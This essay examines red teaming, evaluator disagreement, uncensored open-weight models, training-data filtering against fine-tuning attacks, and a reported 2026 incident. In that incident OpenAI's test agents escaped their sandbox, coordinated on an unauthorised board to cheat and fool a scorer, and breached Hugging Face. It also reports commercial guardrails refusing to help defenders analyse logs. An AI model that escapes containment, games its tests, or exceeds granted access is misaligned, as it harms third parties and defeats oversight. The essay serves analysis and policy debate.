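Testers' backgrounds affect which faults they find. Singh and colleagues distinguish expertise in AI, expertise in a field such as medicine, and knowledge of a particular culture. A student at the 2023 DEF CON event found a gap in a model's knowledge just by asking about her small home town in India. Anthropic's crowdworkers, by comparison, all lived in the United States, and 82% of those who answered a survey were white.

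Singapore has since organised tests with a wider range of people. In late 2024, more than 350 participants from nine countries looked for biased stereotypes in four models, in English and regional languages, according to Singapore AISI's *IMDA's AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025). In one comparison from a later challenge, published by the Singapore government agency IMDA (2026), participants needed 58 techniques and more than an hour to extract protected information in English, while a simple question in Khmer worked immediately. A developer who tested only in English would have missed this gap, though one comparison cannot show how common such gaps are.

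Wider participation does not necessarily benefit the participants. Singh and colleagues object that companies invite the public to test systems only after building them, when it is too late to influence the design. Companies also rarely tell hired testers whether the faults have been fixed, and confidentiality agreements discourage testers from speaking publicly. One student at DEF CON liked the idea of more diverse data but worried that companies were "just harvesting data".

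These criticisms carry weight partly because one of the two organisations behind the study was a partner in the 2023 challenge. Singh and colleagues also found that the public benefited, since participants learned how easily chatbots go wrong and met people who worked in the field. Companies benefit more from the data. A month-long contest in 2025, run with the UK's AI Security Institute, collected 1.8 million attempts to make AI agents misbehave. Gray Swan (2025) counted 62,000 successes and awarded $171,800 in prizes for them, which is less than $3 per success, although many were probably similar.

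In December 2025, Hugging Face held the Open Safeguard Hackathon in San Francisco with OpenAI and ROOST, an organisation that develops open safety tools. Attendance was by invitation, according to OpenAI's *Open Safeguard Hackathon Interest Form* (2025). The 75 participants worked with open safety models, including gpt-oss-safeguard, which classifies messages using a policy that the developer writes. Anyone may download and modify the model, as described in OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025).

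*Open Collaboration in Action*, by Chang, Jernite and Shen, describes teams that tried to jailbreak the models, tested policies in languages other than English for humanitarian work, and built a tool for handling appeals against moderation decisions. The account reports no measured results, so the event is better evidence of interest than of progress. But participants could keep the tools and adapt them to their own needs, which comes closer to the post's aims for small developers than a contest whose data go mainly to large companies.

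### Why results are hard to combine

Shared tests are most useful if developers can compare the results. In 2022, human reviewers often disagreed about which of Anthropic's red-team attacks had succeeded. Researchers now use software for much of this judgment. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) shows that different programs also give conflicting results.

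A review of 76 papers on red teaming found that only five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. Most of the others borrowed a definition from earlier work or relied on the program that evaluated the replies to determine what was harmful.

Wan and colleagues then ran eight evaluators from these papers on the same replies. One looked for refusal phrases, three were classifiers, and four were sets of instructions for GPT-4o. The replies came from two open-weight models, Llama-2 and Llama-3, which the researchers attacked with 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public dataset. For one attack, which added a computer-generated string to each request, the measured success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%.

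Both extremes came from the same 520 replies by Llama-3. A classifier called HarmBench counted about 10 successes, and OpenAI's moderation tool counted about 40. The two also disagreed about which model was weaker:

| Evaluator | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Apparently weaker model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | Llama-2 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 3.5% | 7.7% | Llama-3 |
| Human reviewer | 4.2% | 5.0% | Little difference |

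After correction for multiple comparisons, the gap in the moderation tool's results was statistically significant, but the HarmBench gap was not. The human labels come from a single reviewer, so they are only a point of reference. Even so, the moderation tool was clearly wrong to flag refusals that mentioned bombs, and HarmBench clearly missed many replies containing fake news or fake reviews.

Other disagreements come from different ideas of harm. Suppose someone asks for fake news and the model writes an absurd story that nobody would believe. An evaluator that checks only for refusals will count this as a successful attack, but one that judges by likely harm will not. The measured success rate also depends on the cutoff. When GPT-4o scored replies from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 or more gave a success rate of 4.6%, but counting only 5s gave 1.3%.

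Large differences between attacks are safer to trust. The other attack suppressed the internal signal that leads a model to refuse. All eight evaluators found it far more effective than the added strings, but their estimates of the difference ranged from 58 to 91 percentage points.

The main risk in pooling red-team data is inconsistent labelling. If one developer reported 10 successes in 520 attempts and another reported 40, the second developer's model would look four times as vulnerable, even if both had tested the same model and received the same replies. Developers should share the full replies along with the prompts so that others can regrade them by one standard. Wan and colleagues also recommend that researchers state what they count as harm, report the evaluator's version and cutoff, and check its judgments against a small sample labelled by people. When two models score closely,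 a second evaluator can show whether the ranking holds.

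## The dispute over open and closed models, 2023 to 2026

A company can open its test data, its testing or its model weights without opening the others. Anthropic published its red-team attacks but not the weights of the models attacked. At DEF CON in 2023, the public tested several closed models, which outsiders can use only through the developer's service. Rajani and her co-authors argued for sharing test data and for wider collaboration on testing. They took no explicit position on whether developers should release weights, although their employer, Hugging Face, hosts model weights for download.

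### Lambert's "harmlessness gap"

In a June 2023 essay for his newsletter, Interconnects, called *Open-source LLMs' harmlessness gap*, Lambert argued that open models were gaining ability much faster than anyone was making them safe. New techniques kept reducing the memory needed for training. At the start of 2023, many home graphics cards could handle a model with 7 billion parameters, and Lambert thought the same cards might be able to fine-tune (train further) one with 65 billion by 2024.

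Private companies did almost all the red teaming, and Lambert believed that most of them did it to protect their reputations. Nobody had agreed to pay for the same work on open models. Lambert suggested that Hugging Face could offer RLHF as a service before developers uploaded their models, but expected this to be technically difficult. He also wanted public leaderboards, which ranked models by ability, to include tests for bias or alignment. He hoped for a scorecard of agreed harms that every developer could eventually pass, because rankings encourage developers to race each other.

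Some developers instead made what they called "uncensored" models by taking popular training datasets and deleting replies in which a model declined to comment on a topic. Some of these models did better on automatic tests of helpfulness. The post had treated evasiveness as a drawback of safety training, but evasiveness had also become a reason for people to remove that training altogether.

One reader replied that it was too late for meaningful control because capable open models already existed. If Hugging Face imposed a safety step, the reader argued, developers who objected would host their models elsewhere. The reader also asked, in a comment on Interconnects (2023), "Harmless against what?", and doubted that people with different politics would agree on an answer. Lambert accepted that the debate over what counts as harm would be endless, but wrote that "small wins are still wins" and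 hoped that community norms, and eventually some regulation, would prevent the more predictable harms.

### How people remove guardrails

The argument for restricting weights is that a developer loses control of a model once its weights are public. The developer of a closed model can filter requests, watch for misuse and withdraw the model. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without filters and train it to stop refusing, and the developer cannot recall the copies. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers could consistently undo existing protections with at most several hundred steps of further training. Red teaming with prompts alone, as at the OLMo event, therefore tests only the version that the developer released.

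The security company ThreatDown reported more than 6,000 models on Hugging Face whose publishers advertised the lack of guardrails, with 22 million downloads in 30 days (*The guardrails problem just played out on both sides*). An earlier academic study, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), found 11,598 altered models among more than 700,000 language models on the site, or less than 2%. Hugging Face had flagged about one in six of the altered models as not suitable for all audiences.

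The academic study gives an average of 15,461 downloads per model, which implies about 179 million in total. The tenth most popular model had 2.6 million, so the average is not a good guide to a typical model's downloads. Downloads are also a poor measure of the number of users, because one person or automated system can download the same model many times.

In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, another security firm, 10a Labs (2026), counted 3,471 original models published between January 2024 and early March 2026, along with 8,164 compressed copies that are easier to run on ordinary computers. Three accounts had published 52% of the copies. Removing an original does little once copies exist under other accounts and on other sites, which supports the reader's objection to Lambert. Production of originals rose from about 89 a month to about 338 after a tool released in late 2025 automated much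 of the work.

However, 10a Labs also found that the number of applications using these models began to rise quickly before the tool appeared. The growth coincided with improvements to a service that made the models easy to install. Websites that host models, and the defaults they choose, may therefore have some influence over how many people use an altered model, which is roughly the kind of small win Lambert had in mind, even if they cannot make the model disappear.

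The harm caused by the altered models is harder to measure. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub, a site for sharing code, that used or recommended them. It classified 25% as explicitly malicious, meaning designed for purposes such as fraud or writing malware. The other 75% could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. These figures don't show how many crimes people committed with the applications, or whether they could have done the same with ordinary software.

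### Safeguards that survive alteration

O'Brien and colleagues tried to prevent a model from acquiring dangerous knowledge by removing text related to biological threats from its training data, so that an attacker would have less to recover later.

Their filter had two stages. The first searched each document for words on a list and kept the roughly 92% of documents that contained too few of them to need further checks. A small classifier then estimated whether each remaining document contained the unwanted material. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model. In their strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list had flagged.

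They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters and tested them with multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself. The filtered models did poorly on these questions and showed no loss of general ability. The researchers then acted as attackers and trained the models on text about the missing subject. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, using 300 million tokens (words or parts of words), which was more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training could withstand.

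This is the most direct reply to the claim that nobody can protect an open-weight model, but it has limits. A filtered model could still answer the questions when the researchers gave it a document containing the information. Another technique, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material, helped against this attack. None of the defences withstood further training combined with a supplied document. O'Brien and colleagues point out that an attacker who can find the right document might not need the model much.

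The method also seems to work for specialised knowledge but not for general behaviour. A model needs specialised knowledge to answer a question about a virus, but very little to insult someone. Earlier researchers who filtered out toxic text found that their models sometimes became easier to provoke. The method therefore does little about the offensive language that much early red teaming focused on.

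The models were small and less capable than other open models of their size, so the results may not hold for the strongest systems. Training for 10,000 steps is also not much for someone who already has the equipment. O'Brien and colleagues think good training text may be the real obstacle, because the relatively harmless collection they used and its tests had cost more than $200,000 to create. They did not measure how much such text an attacker would need.

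Meanwhile, the models had improved. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones and described the methods for reducing their risks as immature.

### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. An agent is a model that can use tools and carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents were running on its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, during a test of how well they could exploit software flaws. To measure the most the models could do, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses in its products.

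The agents escaped a test environment that was meant to keep them off the open internet and attacked Hugging Face in search of material that would help them cheat on the test. They obtained internal data, credentials and four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had tampered with its public models or datasets.

OpenAI's later technical report shows that there had been warnings:

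| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training reached the internet without permission, and an OpenAI team noticed some of the activity |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI shut down an internal system that agents had taken over |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again through a different flaw |
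| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing whose models were responsible |
| 19 July | OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced that its models had carried out the attack |

Hugging Face stopped the attack and disclosed it publicly before OpenAI noticed the activity. OpenAI acknowledged that, in hindsight, it could have responded faster to some of the early signs.

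Researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. Their findings appear in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, wrote in a summary that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat and 700 of them had joined the attack.

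The agents had found a general way to obtain the answers within hours. They wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would fail them for obvious cheating, so many attacked Hugging Face to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it. They tried to hide the cheating from the scorer but rarely seemed to want to deceive people. The prototype accounted for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol for about 5%.

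OpenAI concluded that the guardrails in its products would have detected the attack as unsafe. The outside investigators did not check this because their agreement with OpenAI excluded evaluating how effective its safeguards were.

Rajani and her co-authors had urged red teams to simulate models that seek power and act in the world. OpenAI's test resembled this, and the agents did real damage outside the test. Developers who follow the post's advice need secure test environments and staff who will stop a test when agents begin to escape, neither of which the post discussed.

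### Why Hugging Face turned to an open model

Hugging Face's security staff had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse. They first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' guardrails blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the guardrails could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The staff switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. They ran it on their own computers, so they did not have to send the stolen credentials in the logs outside the company.

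The post had warned that filters could make a model evasive, and here they deprived a company of help during an attack.

Andrew Ng, founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, saw the episode as a defeat for closed models. In *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, he pointed out that a closed model had carried out the attack, other closed models had refused to help, and an open one had assisted the defence. He accepts that models should refuse some requests, such as those for clearly criminal acts, but wants more effort to go into responsible use. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, argued that unrestricted open-weight models are vital for cyberdefence, according to The Stack's *We can't build a secure sandbox nor monitor our own model tests*.

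ThreatDown pointed out that OpenAI's decision to reduce the guardrails had made the attack possible. The incident therefore showed both the danger of too few guardrails and the problems caused by poorly targeted ones.

The attack itself is weak evidence against closed models. OpenAI's agents were dangerous partly because they ran without the usual filters, and anyone could run an equally capable open-weight model the same way. OpenAI could also deactivate its prototype and restrict access to it afterwards, which would have been impossible if thousands of people had already downloaded it.

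The defence is better evidence for open weights. Hugging Face needed a model that would read malicious code and that it could run privately. A commercial provider could meet the first need by approving defenders in advance, but could meet the second only by letting them run the model themselves. Still, Hugging Face has a commercial interest in open models, and it cautioned in its own disclosure that the experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised other companies to choose and test a model they can run themselves before an attack.

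### How companies use filters now

Companies have developed alternatives to the canned reply. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards that pass some requests to a weaker model (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). A user whose harmless request triggers these safeguards may still get a useful answer. This is less evasive than a refusal, but a defender with a difficult problem may need the stronger model.

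OpenAI also runs a trusted access programme, which lets approved security teams use its models' cyber abilities for defence. It admitted Hugging Face after the attack. Approving users by identity addresses the problem that the filters ran into, since an attacker and a defender may send exactly the same text. But the programme helps only teams that are accepted before they need it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for dangerous knowledge, in which a company filters it out of a closed model's training data and then lets trusted users connect the model to a database that contains it.

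Governments have given companies a strong reason to make filters strict. In June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to block distribution of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after reports that someone had jailbroken Fable's cyber guardrails (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). It also asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6 Sol until the company could offer assurances about its guardrails. A company that risks losing its market over one jailbreak will probably accept more mistaken refusals. David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser, complained after the Hugging Face attack that such limits only made American companies less competitive.

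### Proposals on open weights and mandatory testing

The attack came as US officials were considering limits on Chinese open-weight models. On 16 July, Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3, which scored near the top of industry benchmarks. Four days later, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported signs of a possible ban. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported that China's government was also considering limits on exports of AI technology, including open-weight models.

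Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, objected that a ban would have deprived Hugging Face of the model it used to defend itself. Sherman accepted that Chinese models could contain hidden backdoors, but wanted officials to weigh specific uses and risks instead of judging models by their country of origin. The White House backed off for the time being after opposition from Silicon Valley, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*.

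In August the Trump administration told leading AI companies that it would not safety-test open-weight models, according to two sources cited in Reuters' *Trump advisers tell AI firms they will not safety-test open-weight models* (2026). Its new framework relied on voluntary cooperation and left out open models, Axios reported in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Voluntary testing was never likely to reach Chinese developers, but the exemption also covers American ones, and open models are the hardest to correct after release.

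More than 250 organisations, including Nvidia and Microsoft, signed a letter that summer in favour of open weights. They argued that open models widen access, increase competition and contribute to security, and asked for targeted measures instead of sweeping restrictions. Slater (2026) explains in *Supporting Openness & Safety* that lawmakers write many safety bills on the assumption that a single company controls how people use its product, which is often untrue of open development. Open-source developers in California persuaded lawmakers to amend some bills to allow for this while keeping the bills' safety aims.

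Support for compulsory testing grew during the autumn, including among the companies that would be tested. In September, OpenAI asked Congress for national rules with independent assessment and evaluations before release, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed outside testing and government power to block risky training.

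Members of Congress disagree about the states' role in regulating AI. A Senate draft would let the federal government block unsafe models but would override state AI laws, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The SAFE AI Act, which two Democrats and a Republican in the House outlined on 19 November, would let states adopt stronger protections. It would require developers of the most advanced models to have safety frameworks, report incidents, and let outsiders check their work, and it would create an emergency power to stop dangerous models. The sponsors were still asking for comments on the text, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

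Such an emergency power would work best on closed models, because a developer can shut down its own service. For open weights, the last good opportunity to act is before release. An article in Just Security, *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, proposes that every model, including Chinese open-weight ones, should have to pass tests for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks before entering the US market. A ban on sales would not remove copies people had already downloaded, but it could discourage businesses from using a model that had failed the tests.

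Such tests would be of little use for an open-weight model if the testers only tried prompts. They would also have to try removing its guardrails and training it on dangerous material, as O'Brien and colleagues did. They would then have to decide how much effort by an attacker the model should withstand.
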